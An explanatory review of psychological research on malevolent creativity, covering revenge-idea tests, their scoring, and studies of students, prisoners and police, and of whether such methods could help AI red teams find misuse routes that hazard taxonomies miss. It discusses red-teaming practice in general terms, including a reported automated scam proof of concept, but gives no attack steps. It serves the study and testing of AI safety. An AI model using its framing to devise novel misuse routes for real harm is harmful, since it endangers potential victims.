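# Malevolent creativity research and the search for new AI misuse routes

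## What malevolent creativity is and what red teams hope to learn from it

Malevolent creativity is the production of ideas that are both original and intended to harm someone. Psychologists study it mostly with short written tests. A volunteer might read about a neighbour who refuses to pay for work already done, then have a few minutes to think up inventive ways of getting even. Interest has grown quickly. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (2025), an article by psychologists in Graz, Groningen and Amsterdam, reports 182 papers on "dark creativity" in the Scopus database by July 2025. That label also covers creative ideas that cause unintended harm.

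The research is relevant to a problem in testing artificial intelligence (AI). Developers now commonly have testers play the attacker and try to make a system do harm, which is called red teaming. Testers can only try the harms they think of, and some work from published lists, which contain only what their compilers already knew about. Whether the psychologists' methods could help testers think of other harms is an open question, and the answer depends largely on what "creative" means when the idea is harmful.

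### How a harmful idea can count as creative

Creativity researchers mostly define a creative idea as one that is both original and effective. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, describe this definition as widely accepted but hard to turn into a score. Neither originality nor effectiveness is enough on its own. Pearson (2020), in *The Value of Malevolent Creativity*, gives the example of a mass-produced kitchen knife, which is useful but which nobody would call creative. Kant's "original nonsense" is new but entirely useless.

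Until recently, philosophers and psychologists fairly consistently took effectiveness, the second part of the definition, to mean value for society. On that reading, a new instrument of torture cannot be creative, yet people do call such things creative in ordinary speech. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) argues from this usage that creativity is an ability, which may usually be a virtue in humans but doesn't have to be.

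In the 2008 paper on terrorism and crime that started the current wave of research, David Cropley, James Kaufman and Arthur Cropley judged effectiveness from the standpoint of the person with the goal. An act that achieves that person's purpose counts as effective, however bad it is for everyone else. In *Creativity and Crime*, Cropley and Cropley similarly define creativity as novelty that is useful for the purposes of whoever generates it.

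The attacks of 11 September 2001 were their starkest case. According to *Malevolent Innovation* (2010), a later chapter on the same work, the 2008 paper measured the attacks against four criteria for a functional product: novelty, relevance and effectiveness, elegance, and generalizability. It also described how the novelty wore off, which the chapter calls "decay". The passengers on United Airlines Flight 93, which was hijacked later, responded quite differently, and that attack achieved much less than the others. On this account, an idea's originality depends on when it is used and what its targets already know.

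Pearson takes an objection to the functional definition from the philosopher Berys Gaut. Under that definition, the plot would not have been creative if someone had foiled it, even though any inventiveness it had lay in thinking it up. Gaut instead requires a thing to be good of its kind, so a terrorist plan need only be good as a plan. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply that any product belongs to many kinds at once, and that a novel torture device that kills too quickly would still seem creative. They drop the value condition altogether. David Novitz keeps the condition and relabels the whole category "ingenious destructiveness". Pearson accepts none of these views and locates the value in the surprise that an original thing gives the onlooker.

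Gaut's definition is the most usable for testing. Nobody carries out the ideas from a psychology test, so a definition that required success would leave nothing to score. Gaut's definition still requires someone to judge whether an untried plan would work, separately from whether it is new.

Malevolent creativity is intended to cause harm, whereas negative creativity causes harm unintentionally. Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues (2020), in *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry?*, illustrate negative creativity with an employee who finds clever ways to avoid office work at the expense of coworkers. An employee who devises an original way to sabotage a colleague is malevolently creative, even if the colleague ends up no worse off than in the first case. Intent is harder to measure than to define, because a volunteer who lists thirty unusual uses for a brick may include a weapon or two just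 by listing so many. Partly for that reason, Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues explicitly ask for original revenge ideas in the Malevolent Creativity Test (MCT), which they built at the University of Graz.

### From having an idea to carrying it out

Having a harmful idea is one step in a longer process. Stage models of creativity begin with problem construction, in which a person decides what the problem is and what would count as solving it. Idea generation follows. During evaluation, the person judges how original, useful or risky each idea is, and often forecasts what would happen if anyone tried it. During selection, the person commits to one or more ideas and drops the others, and during implementation, the person acts on them. Researchers call the implementation of harmful ideas malevolent innovation.

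People can define the same problem differently before they think of any solutions. Volunteers in Graz were asked for harmful ideas for dealing with a neighbour who would not pay, but some planned a long talk with the neighbour, and others decided that the real problem was the lack of a written agreement. Across creativity research, people who are better at defining problems also score higher on creativity tests, with a mean correlation of 0.29. Psychologists have not yet run the equivalent study for malevolent problems, so nobody knows whether people who come up with unusual harms are better at inventing answers or saw a different problem from the start.

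Less is known about the later stages than about generation. People are often poor judges of their own ideas and worse at choosing among them. Outside judges may also be biased. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* describes a pilot in which 21 participants rated 46 pairs of aggressive acts, each pair consisting of a plain version and a creative version of the same act. They found the creative versions funnier and more surprising, and rated their short-term consequences as less severe, though their ratings of physical and mental harm did not differ significantly. A sample this small gives only a hint, but it suggests that people who rank imaginative harms by seriousness might underrate the more creative ones.

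Researchers who study creativity and innovation in general usually estimate that 70 to 90 per cent of creative ideas are never realised. Tests of malevolent creativity focus almost entirely on generating ideas, which psychologists who want to predict behaviour regard as a serious limitation. This matters less to a red team, which wants to find the ideas but doesn't want anyone to act on them. The team still needs to evaluate and select ideas, because investigating each one it keeps takes time.

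### Red teaming, taxonomies and checklists

Red teaming began in military war-gaming, where a team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace how it spread to cybersecurity, where teams simulate break-ins, and then to the testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. It adds that the field has no consensus on what red teaming covers or how to assess it.

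Microsoft's red team imitates both scammers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the team's experience with more than 100 products. Research on malevolent creativity is relevant to the scammers. It might help red teams find misuse pathways, the routes by which someone could deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. It has little to offer when a chatbot gives a distressed person bad advice or an image generator draws every secretary as a woman, because nobody intends harm in either case.

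A hazard taxonomy is a published list of AI harms sorted into categories, often in layers that run from broad headings, such as physical harm, down to specific harms. Checklist-based red teaming uses a prepared list of this kind to determine what testers try, while open-ended red teaming lets testers choose which harms to look for. Real exercises range between the two. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk area with its own subcategories. Where a team falls in this range depends partly on professional habit. In 22 interviews with people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that a practitioner's discipline shaped whether they treated the work as exploration or classification.

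Checklists let two teams compare results and make testers less likely to forget a serious, well-known harm. But they also limit what testers search for. Feffer and colleagues call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery", and point out that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never asked to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues make a similar point about safety benchmarks, the standard sets of test prompts on which developers score their models, which they say measure "preexisting notions of harm". When newer models seemed likely to be more persuasive than older chatbots, the Microsoft team had to work out for itself how a criminal might exploit that, and built a proof of concept for automated telephone-style scams.

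Lists also become less useful as they are used. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming inside organisations, found that defence teams who see a taxonomy in advance often strengthen the system against those patterns, so the known categories turn up less. One interviewee's red team was told to devise new strategies and leave out the old ones. The 2008 paper described much the same loss of effectiveness in the hijackings, but here it is partly good news because the defences have improved.

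### The hope, in parts that evidence can test

Taxonomies record harms that somebody has already seen or imagined. A procedure that reliably elicits original harmful ideas from people or language models might therefore reveal misuse routes that the taxonomies leave out. Such a procedure, called an ideation protocol, is a fixed set of instructions, roles, time limits and steps for eliciting ideas. The hope that it will reveal new routes depends on four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

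One claim is that the method yields more original ideas than people would have had without it. Psychologists can test this directly by having raters score originality or by counting how rare an idea is in the sample. Either way, the result is relative to a particular group. An idea that only one student in a Graz laboratory wrote down may already be familiar to the police. *Creative Priming* (2026), a paper on creativity in language models, uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to whoever produced them and ideas that are new in all of human history, and notes that the second kind of novelty is nearly impossible to verify.

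Saying that some of the ideas fall outside existing taxonomies is a further claim. This kind of novelty sits between Boden's two kinds and is easier to check than historical novelty, because a taxonomy is a finite document that a rater can read through. The result depends heavily on how finely the taxonomy divides harms. Almost any way of injuring people fits under "physical harm", so hardly any idea is new at that level. If the categories are specific harms, a small variation on a known crime may count as new. A study that reports ideas "outside the taxonomy" therefore has to state which taxonomy and level it used, and preferably show that independent raters agreed.

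The ideas also have to be feasible. An idea may be missing from existing taxonomies because it is nonsense, and a method that rewards strangeness could produce many such ideas. Malevolent creativity tests do little to filter them out. In the Graz test, raters score how original and how malevolent each idea is, and the main score counts malevolent ideas that are at least moderately original. Raters don't score whether the revenge would work, so the test largely leaves out effectiveness, which is half of the standard definition of creativity. For AI misuse, red teams can partly check feasibility by testing whether the system supplies what the idea requires. Feasibility also depends on factors outside the model, such as what the attacker would still need to know or obtain.

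For someone deciding what to fund, the most important claim is that the approach finds more than a checklist would for the same effort. Testing this requires a comparison group with equal people, hours and computing time. If a workshop produces forty unlisted ideas without such a comparison, we can't tell whether another method would have done as well. The comparison should also count what the creative group missed, because testers looking for unusual harms may skip the common ones. It should include ordinary open-ended red teaming too, since the Microsoft team found its scam scenario without any help from psychology. Bullwinkel and colleagues believe that red teaming can find new categories of harm but takes much more human effort than benchmarks. Their report is based on practice and has no control condition.

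Nobody appears to have published a trial of a malevolent creativity test in AI red teaming. An initial search found none, and neither did further searches of arXiv and the web up to early December 2026, which did not cover PubMed. The closest work from AI research, by Feffer and colleagues, draws on creativity research, including studies of the effect of telling people to "be creative", but uses no malevolent creativity test. In psychology, *Harnessing Harm*, by d'Amato, Theobald and colleagues, reviews how AI might amplify malevolent creativity. *AI Made Me Do It?*, by Theobald, d'Amato and colleagues, reports an experiment with 180 participants on how people use AI when generating malevolent ideas. Both papers are about people who do harm with the help of AI, and neither aims to improve the testing of AI systems.

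## The Malevolent Creativity Test and how it is scored

Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues in Graz built the MCT because earlier methods gave them too little data to analyse. Some researchers had asked for creative ideas of any kind and then picked out the harmful ones, which were rare. Others had asked directly for revenge ideas but used only one scenario. In the MCT, participants think of ways to take revenge in several scenarios, each with a time limit. This makes it much like an ordinary test of divergent thinking, in which people give as many different answers as they can to an open question.

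### Twelve minutes of imaginary revenge

The volunteers were 105 people aged 18 to 39, most of them students. They sat in groups of two to seven, with partitions between the desks, and wore noise-cancelling headphones. Each scenario appeared on a screen with a matching photograph, and the volunteers had to picture it happening to them. In the dispute over unpaid work, a neighbour denies having agreed to pay for help with renovations. The other three scenarios involve a rude classmate who spills coffee on an expensive book, a roommate who throws a party during exam season, and an unfair romantic rival. Volunteers had three minutes per scenario to write their ideas on paper.

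The researchers asked volunteers for as many original ideas as possible for getting back at the wrongdoer or sabotaging them, without the act being traceable to the volunteer. The researchers also stressed that the situation was hypothetical, so volunteers could write down things that were untypical of them or that they would never do. They added this reassurance because people tend to hold back harmful ideas to look decent. They didn't run a version without it, so its effect is unknown, but few volunteers seem to have held back much, since raters judged 91.2 per cent of all the ideas to be at least slightly malevolent.

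The scenarios also seem to have been annoying enough. The volunteers rated how provoked people would feel in such situations in real life, and the average was 4.37 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### How six ideas become a score of three

Four experienced raters read the answers. They left out repetitions and ideas with no malice, and the number of ideas that remained was the person's fluency. Each rater then scored every remaining idea for originality, from 1 ("not original") to 4 ("very original"). They also scored malevolence from 1 to 4, giving a 1 to talking badly about the wrongdoer and a 4 to ideas involving bodily harm.

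The main result is the total malevolent creativity score, which is the number of malevolent ideas whose average originality rating across the four raters is at least 2 ("moderately original"). In the paper's example for the neighbour scenario, a volunteer writes six ideas, and four of them are malevolent, so fluency is four. Three of those four reach the originality cut-off, so the total score is three.

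The real volunteers scored lower than the one in the example. On average they produced 16.4 malevolent ideas over the four scenarios, and about a third of these (5.4) counted towards the total. Scores ranged from zero to 17. Mean originality was 1.80, below the cut-off. So most of the harmful ideas were fairly ordinary, even though the volunteers were explicitly told to be original.

The cut-off also discards a lot of information. An idea that all four raters consider very original adds one point, and so does an idea that barely qualifies. An idea rated 3, 2, 2 and 1 has a mean of exactly 2 and counts, but if the first rater had given it a 2, the mean would be 1.75 and it wouldn't count. Once an idea is slightly malevolent, any further malevolence makes no difference to the total.

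Agreement between the raters was high for judgements of this kind. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. It was 0.98 for fluency, 0.91 for originality and 0.88 for malevolence. At least for fluency, the researchers specify the "consistency" version of the statistic, which ignores whether one rater is always stricter than the others. But because the cut-off of 2 is absolute, a stricter panel could agree just as well and still award much lower totals, so comparing raw scores from different laboratories is risky.

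Agreement between raters also doesn't show that they kept originality and malevolence apart. People whose ideas were rated more original also tended to have them rated more malevolent, with a correlation of 0.62. Inventive people may imagine harsher revenge. But the same four raters gave both scores, and an idea's nastiness may have made it seem more original to them. The data don't show which explanation is right. The originality score might therefore partly measure shock, which matters to anyone who wants to use the test to find unfamiliar harms.

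Performance was fairly consistent from one scenario to the next. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.78 for the total score, 0.89 for fluency, 0.71 for originality and 0.66 for malevolence. The test is therefore somewhat better at measuring how many harmful ideas a person produces than how original or malevolent they are.

### Other ways to measure the same thing

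One alternative uses a standard creativity test, the alternate uses task, in which people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Raters then pick out the harmful uses. Some researchers like this method because volunteers aren't asked for harmful ideas, so any malice is their own. But volunteers list very few harmful uses, and those may not be creative. Hao, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *A New Tool to Measure Malevolent Creativity*, object that hitting someone with a brick is malevolent but not new. They also describe a stricter method, in which raters score each idea from 0 to 5 for malevolence and originality and count only ideas that score at least 3 on both. This ensures that the counted ideas are both malevolent and original, but a volunteer may have none that qualify.

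Zivi, Giancola and colleagues (2025), in *Field dependent-independent cognitive style as a predictor of malevolent creativity*, avoided the shortage by asking 191 people directly for original and harmful uses of a brick, a fork and a shovel, with two minutes for each. This loses the older version's one clear advantage, which was that the malice was spontaneous. Two judges then gave each person's whole set of answers a single mark from 1 to 5 for how uncommon, remote and clever it was, and they agreed very closely (0.96). A single mark rewards long lists less directly than the Graz total does, but it doesn't show which idea earned it.

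Another approach is to describe a social problem and ask only for solutions. *The Social Context of Malevolent Creativity* (2025) used this method with 217 students at an American university. Three of the problems were unpleasant: a friend who disrupts a class, a hostile manager who misrepresents the student's work, and a roommate who plays loud music. Three others were everyday tasks, such as finding different ways to tell a friend the meal they cooked tastes bad. Students had three minutes for each. The researchers did not ask for creative answers because they thought even this might encourage malevolent ones.

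The students gave significantly more malevolent answers to the unpleasant problems. The researchers attribute this to the social context, but the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too. A feud with a manager offers more opportunity for harm, such as sabotage, than looking for ways to criticise a friend's cooking. The method is better suited to finding out who turns to harm without being told to than who is good at inventing it, because a person with a great talent for devising harm could score zero by suggesting a polite conversation.

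Questionnaires measure malevolent creativity without having people generate ideas. Hao and colleagues developed the Malevolent Creativity Behavior Scale, on which people rate how often they do or think of 13 things, from 0 for "never" to 4 for "usually". One item is about having ideas for pranks. The researchers group the items into hurting people, lying and playing tricks. The scale is quick to complete and needs no raters. In China, 908 people completed it online. Cronbach's alpha was 0.80 for the whole scale but only 0.61 for the three items on tricks.

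According to *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, most of the scale's items capture malevolence but not originality. The scale also mixes having ideas with acting on them, and it counts lying to simplify a problem, which may not be meant to hurt anyone, alongside finding new ways to punish people. In a separate group of 128 students, Hao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the scale and the number of revenge ideas they produced. Correlations between scale and test scores in later studies range from 0.14 to 0.36, so the two evidently measure rather different things.

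Researchers have also begun to update the scale for new technology. *The impact of social exclusion on malevolent creativity in college students*, a 2026 article on students in Shanghai, uses a nine-item version with an item that mentions fake chat logs and images made with AI. The item is about having noticed classmates who do such things, so someone could agree with it because they are observant or because their classmates do these things often, without ever having had a malevolent idea.

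### Scoring by rarity

Hao's group also uses its own revenge task, which scores originality differently. In the scenario, a student called Wei runs into another student, Ming, whose computer breaks. Wei blames Ming and runs off without apologising. Volunteers think of ways for Ming to get revenge without being discovered. The 2016 paper scored only the number of ideas. Later studies also counted how often each idea appeared in the sample. *The inhibitory effect of moral emotions on malevolent creativity* (Fu and Zhang, 2022) gives the thresholds for this score. An idea scores 2 points if its frequency is 1 per cent or less, 1 point if it is above 1 per cent but no more than 5 per cent, and 0 if it is higher.

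Suppose that 200 people take the test and the percentages refer to people. An idea given by one or two of them scores 2 points, an idea given by three to ten scores 1, and an idea given by more than ten scores 0. The advantage is that originality depends on how many people in the sample had the idea, not on personal taste, as it does for the raters in Graz. Raters still have to judge whether two differently worded ideas are the same. If they group ideas broadly, most will count as common, but if they make very fine distinctions, nearly all will count as rare.

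An idea may also be rare because it is silly, and the points don't reflect that. The same idea can score differently from one study to the next. In a very small sample, no idea can get the top score. With 50 people, even an idea that only one person gives has a frequency of 2 per cent, which is too high.

Fu and Zhang add up the originality points of all of a person's ideas, so writing more ideas helps here too. They then standardise the fluency, originality and harmfulness scores and add them together, so a person can make up for unoriginal ideas by writing a lot of harmful ones, which the Graz cut-off doesn't allow. Original ideas were rare in their study as well. People in the neutral group averaged 2.58 malevolent ideas in five minutes and 0.44 originality points, so most of these ideas must have scored zero.

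### Who gets higher scores

Several measures correlate positively with the total score on the Graz test. The correlations below are on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 9 per cent.

People who produced more ideas on a conventional German test of divergent thinking had higher malevolent creativity totals (a correlation of 0.36). But neither fluency (0.07) nor originality (0.11) on the conventional test had much relation to how original their revenge ideas were on average. General creative ability therefore seems to help people write a larger number of harmful ideas, so more of them meet the scoring threshold. This isn't strong evidence that creative people have no advantage in quality, because the researchers could score conventional originality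 on only one subtest, and its instructions emphasised number and variety.

Antagonism, a personality trait that combines manipulativeness, deceitfulness and grandiosity, had the strongest correlation with scores (0.42). Anger at the start of the session also went with higher scores (0.30). But average anger was only 1.36 on a scale from 1 to 7, so this correlation reflects small differences among mostly calm people. Conventional fluency, antagonism and anger each explained some variation in scores that the others didn't. The full model, which also included gender and other personality traits, explained 33 per cent of the variation. Men scored higher than women on average (6.3 against 4.6), but the difference was no longer significant once the model accounted for personality.

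*Self-Reports of Past Malevolent Behavior and Narcissism as Predictors of Malevolent Creativity* (Ceballos, Sweet and Westerberg, 2026), a recent study from Texas, found weaker relationships. The researchers gave 248 undergraduates the neighbour scenario online, with no time limit. The Graz-style total correlated at 0.18 with the self-report scale, 0.17 with narcissism and 0.16 with how provoked the students felt. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others strategically, were not significantly related to it. The full models explained between 7 and 9 per cent of the variation. Measurement may explain part of the gap, since one scenario gives a less stable score than four, and the researchers measured creativity with a single question about how students saw their own problem-solving.

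Ceballos and colleagues also removed six people from the main analysis because their scores were extremely high. That is reasonable in a study of typical students, and the results were broadly similar when they put the six back and trimmed the most extreme values. But a red team looking for inventive testers would be more interested in those six than in the other 248. The researchers also excluded two students who didn't go along with the task, for example by answering that they would not seek revenge.

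Thinking style may matter as well as personality. Zivi and colleagues timed how quickly people could find a simple shape hidden in a complicated figure, a standard test of how well someone ignores distracting surroundings. Faster people scored higher for harmful uses of objects, and speed explained an additional 6.5 per cent of the variation in those scores after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, mood, ethical views and the wish to make a good impression. It explained 2.8 per cent for a task in which people wrote offensive captions for cartoons. It was not significantly related to the self-report scale.

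The contrast between tests and questionnaires holds across many studies. *Antecedents of malevolent creativity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies with 21,619 participants. Harmful traits such as aggression and psychopathy had an average correlation of 0.34 with malevolent creativity, and adverse situations such as exclusion or unfair treatment had one of 0.26. But the order of these two correlations reverses depending on how malevolent creativity was measured. The table separates studies that used revenge tests, including the one from Graz, from studies that used the self-report scale.

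| Average correlation with | Revenge tests | Self-report scale |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse situations | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Harmful personality traits | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Zhu and colleagues think the scale measures a lasting tendency, while the tests put people in a conflict and measure their reaction. The difference for situations remained after they controlled for age, country, study quality and other features. The difference for traits was only marginal after the same controls, and the figure of 0.17 comes from just five studies.

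The high figure of 0.40 may have a simpler explanation. Aggressive people who fill in a questionnaire about revenge and lying are partly describing their aggression a second time. If so, much of the evidence that people with nasty traits are especially creative at harming others shows only that they have those traits. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* comes close to this view, reporting that links with dark traits become much weaker, or vanish, when other people rate the originality of the ideas.

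### Threat, exclusion and other triggers

Situations are easier to study than traits because researchers can create them. *The Social Context of Malevolent Creativity* describes a 1999 experiment by Clark and James in which students did a clerical task in exchange for promised lottery tickets. Only half received them. The cheated students then produced more malevolent ideas on problems unrelated to the tickets.

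In a 2019 study of 192 students, Matthijs Baas and colleagues used money to create a sense of threat. *Social threat unlocks the dark side of creativity, study finds* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the students played a game in which a partner could either cooperate or betray them. Some stood to lose a lot from betrayal and others only a little. Afterwards, those with more to lose thought of more malevolent uses for a brick and more aggressive tactics for a negotiation. The Graz group later found a similar effect of social exclusion. Volunteers randomly assigned to be left out scored higher on a revenge task, even though its targets had nothing to do with the exclusion.

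Cues about what is acceptable can also affect malevolent creativity. *Creativity for Deliberate Harm* (2018), by Gutworth, Cushenbery and Hunter, reports two laboratory experiments in which formal and informal cues predicted malevolent creativity even after accounting for personality and cognitive ability. *Fast and furious* (2015), by Harris and Reiter-Palmon, found that the effect of a situation depends on the person. The people most likely to respond to a provoking problem with malevolently creative ideas were those who tended not to plan ahead and had more implicit aggression, meaning aggression they are not aware of.

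Other feelings can lower scores. Fu and Zhang had 109 students write about something they felt guilty about, something they were grateful for, or an ordinary day, and then gave them the task about Ming's computer. The guilt and gratitude groups scored lower than the neutral group. The topic students wrote about accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in total scores, 8 per cent in fluency and 10 per cent in originality. Guilt lowered total scores mainly through negative mood. This casts some doubt on the idea that bad moods in general make people more malevolent, and suggests that anger is a special case.

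These experiments make it fairly clear that provocation leads people to produce more harmful ideas, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the true correlation for adverse situations in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.03 and 0.54, a range that includes no effect. Baas is also cautious about his own results. He told Dolan that "it is a big leap" from thinking of aggressive uses for a brick "to malevolent creativity in the real world".

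### From an unpaid neighbour to AI misuse

Nearly all of this research concerns small grudges between people who know each other. But people may misuse AI without holding a grudge. Someone who uses an AI system for fraud, for instance, wants money and may never meet the victims. It's not obvious that people who are good at getting back at a roommate would also be good at thinking of new frauds, and none of these studies tested whether they are.

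The findings on triggers are also of limited use to red teams. Anger, threat and exclusion seem to make people more willing to think about harm, or to put more effort into it, but red-team testers have already agreed to do so in order to prevent it. A red team would like to know who has more original ideas when everyone is trying, and the research offers little evidence on this. In Graz, creative people produced more ideas that qualified, but their average originality was no higher. The result on finding hidden shapes is more promising because the judges rated quality, but it comes from a single study that used bricks, forks and shovels.

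A larger difficulty is that the MCT does not measure the knowledge that AI misuse requires. Everyone who takes the test knows what neighbours and roommates are like, and the scenarios contain everything else a volunteer needs. This is deliberate, since a test that required expertise would partly measure that expertise. But to think of a way to misuse an AI system, a person has to know something about what the system can do, and often about the people or institutions it could harm. Microsoft's telephone-scam scenario depended on knowledge of that kind. Knowledge may matter even for petty revenge, since prison officers outscored prisoners on a version of the test, possibly because of what the officers had seen at work.

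The raters don't score feasibility, so the instruction to avoid being traced has no effect on the total. An answer that would quickly get its author caught can earn the same point as one that wouldn't.

The scoring also rewards quantity. The Graz total correlated at 0.65 with the number of malevolent ideas. A volunteer with twelve moderately original ideas scores 12, while a volunteer with a single exceptionally original idea scores 1. This makes some sense for psychologists comparing people, because a count over many ideas is more reliable than a judgement of one. But a red team looking for a harm nobody has listed might well prefer the second volunteer.

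MCT scoring removes repeated ideas within one person's answers but not between people, so if ten volunteers have the same moderately original idea, each gets a point for it. A red team of ten such testers would have found only one idea. Rarity scoring handles this better because an idea scores lower the more people have it. But an idea that is rare among students may still have been in the published taxonomies for years.

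## Whether high scorers resemble real offenders or act on their ideas

Most people who have taken the MCT are students with no known history of serious harm. If the test measures a talent that offenders use, people in prison ought to do well on it. Perchtold-Stefan, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *Criminal Genius or Everyday Villain*, were the first to compare prisoners with other people on the test. They recruited 140 prisoners at a maximum-security prison in Oradea, Romania, 122 police officers who worked in or around it, and 106 members of the public. All the participants were men. The researchers expected the prisoners to score higher than the other two groups.

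A little over half of the prisoners had convictions for violent crimes such as murder or assault. Others had been imprisoned for theft, drug trafficking or driving without a licence. Sentences across the group ranged from seven months to 30 years.

### Prisoners, police officers and the public

All the men filled in the self-report scale from Hao's group and then took a modified MCT. It had six scenarios instead of four and asked for only one idea in each, which the researchers thought would suit people who weren't used to creativity tests. The highest possible total was six, and the men couldn't raise their scores by listing more ideas. This makes the study more useful than most to a red team that cares about the quality of ideas.

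| | Prisoners | Police officers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean self-report score (0 to 52) | 9.20 | 4.74 | 7.19 |
| Offered no malevolent idea in any scenario | 22% | 21% | 25% |
| Mean MCT total for the rest (0 to 6) | 0.95 | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| University education | 11% | 36% | 45% |

The prisoners reported the most malevolent creativity in daily life, though all three groups placed themselves near the bottom of the scale. The prisoners scored clearly higher than the police, but their lead over the public fell just short of statistical significance and came mainly from the questions about lying. On the questions about hurting people, the prisoners' answers were close to the public's. Life in prison may partly explain their higher score. The researchers point out that prison may itself encourage deception, since inmates who want a phone or drugs have to get them past the guards.

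Many men refused to think up revenge, even though the researchers told them that the situations were hypothetical. Some wrote that they would never do such a thing, and others proposed a calm talk with the wrongdoer. The researchers excluded the 22.6 per cent who refused in every scenario, which left 285 men. The refusal rate was almost the same in all three groups. Even with one idea per scenario, the average man offered a malevolent idea only 44 per cent of the time. In the original Graz study, raters judged more than nine in ten ideas to be at least slightly malevolent. Students seem to go along with the task much more readily than other adults do.

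The police had the highest totals on the test, but only their lead over the prisoners was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.046, where the conventional threshold is 0.05). Group membership accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in totals. The police advantage was no longer significant when the researchers took age and education into account (p = 0.096). About 41 per cent of the prisoners had gone no further than eighth grade, while every police officer had gone further. Refusals also left the study with fewer than the 301 men the researchers had calculated they needed to detect small to medium-sized differences reliably.

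The separate scores for originality and malevolence showed no significant differences, but they are hard to interpret. Average originality was 0.99 on a scale that starts at 1, so scenarios without a malevolent idea must have counted as zero. A man could therefore get a low originality score by declining to answer. A rough calculation from the published averages gives 3.2 malevolent ideas per prisoner, 3.4 per member of the public and 3.6 per police officer. About 41 per cent of the police officers' ideas reached the originality cut-off, compared with 29 per cent of the prisoners' and 31 per cent of the public's. If the police advantage is real, it therefore had more to do with the originality of their ideas than with their willingness to give them.

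### Why the prisoners did not do better

The prisoners may have held back, because writing a revenge plan in prison could seem unwise, whatever the researchers promised about confidentiality. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because prisoners refused no more often than anyone else. A wary prisoner could have offered something tame instead of refusing, but the prisoners' malevolence scores were about the same as the other groups', so there is no sign of this. The police also had reason to be cautious, because they had careers to protect.

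The test may also have suited the prisoners poorly. In earlier studies, the psychologist Russell Eisenman found prisoners mostly uncreative on structured tasks but inventive in antisocial situations. The MCT has a strict time limit, and its scenarios involve spilled coffee and stolen office lunches. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues suggest that prisoners might outperform everyone else on scenarios about crime or prison life. Nobody has tested this, but if they're right, inventiveness depends on knowing the setting.

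Long confinement may also weaken the mental skills that timed tests require, such as planning and self-control. Prisoners with longer sentences did have somewhat lower totals (a correlation of about −0.2), but sentence length doesn't measure time served, and it also depends on the crime. Men in prison for drug crimes scored higher than those in prison for murder, who tend to get long sentences. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the groups had only 15 and 29 men and the overall difference between six types of crime was not significant.

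Criminal experience doesn't seem to produce high scores either. In *Personality Traits as Predictors of Malevolent Creative Ideation in Offenders*, an earlier study of 130 men at the same prison, Szabó, Körmendi and colleagues (2022) found that more experienced offenders reported more malevolent ideas, but the study had no comparison group and relied on self-reports. In the later study, men with an earlier first conviction did score slightly higher on the MCT itself, but total scores had almost no correlation with the number of crimes committed (0.02) or with previous imprisonment (−0.01).

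On the traits that the researchers measured, people with high MCT totals did not especially resemble the prisoners. Prisoners scored higher than both other groups on psychopathy and impulsiveness, but neither trait was related to MCT totals across the whole sample (correlations of 0.02 and 0.05). Szabó and colleagues had found that Machiavellianism predicted self-reported malevolent ideas among prisoners, but in the later study people who scored higher on it tended to have slightly lower MCT totals. The police also scored a little higher on Machiavellianism than the prisoners did.

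Police officers and members of the public who reported more malevolent creativity in daily life on the questionnaire also scored higher on the MCT, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.35. Among the prisoners, the group of most interest here, the correlation was only 0.08. Some prisoners may have exaggerated to look tough or misjudged their own abilities, but the questionnaire may also have been accurate and the test may have missed what they could do.

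### Whether the police learned from watching offenders

Corinna Perchtold-Stefan, Eric Rietzschel and Matthijs Baas later offered another explanation in *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*. Police officers who work with prisoners see and hear about many ways of harming people, and may have built up a store of ideas without ever using them. If so, people can learn an offender's methods without sharing an offender's motives, and experience in fraud investigation or content moderation might be more useful to red teams than a talent for thinking up revenge.

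The evidence for this explanation is thin. If watching offenders helps, the police should have outscored the public as well as the prisoners. Their average score was higher than the public's, even though fewer of them had been to university, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.151). The researchers didn't measure what the officers had learned at work or ask where their ideas came from. Officers also differ from other people in ways unrelated to watching criminals, such as having been selected for the job.

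A study of true-crime fans provides an indirect test. In *Do Fans of Violent Stories Show a Higher Potential for Creative Harm*, Perchtold-Stefan, Cropley and colleagues (2026) reasoned that people who regularly watch or listen to accounts of real crimes might collect ideas from them. They gave 160 people a shortened MCT online and asked how often they consumed true crime. Consumption had almost no correlation with total score (0.02) or originality (0.03). In a second study of 307 people, heavier consumers produced a slightly larger number of malevolent ideas, but the ideas were no more original or harmful.

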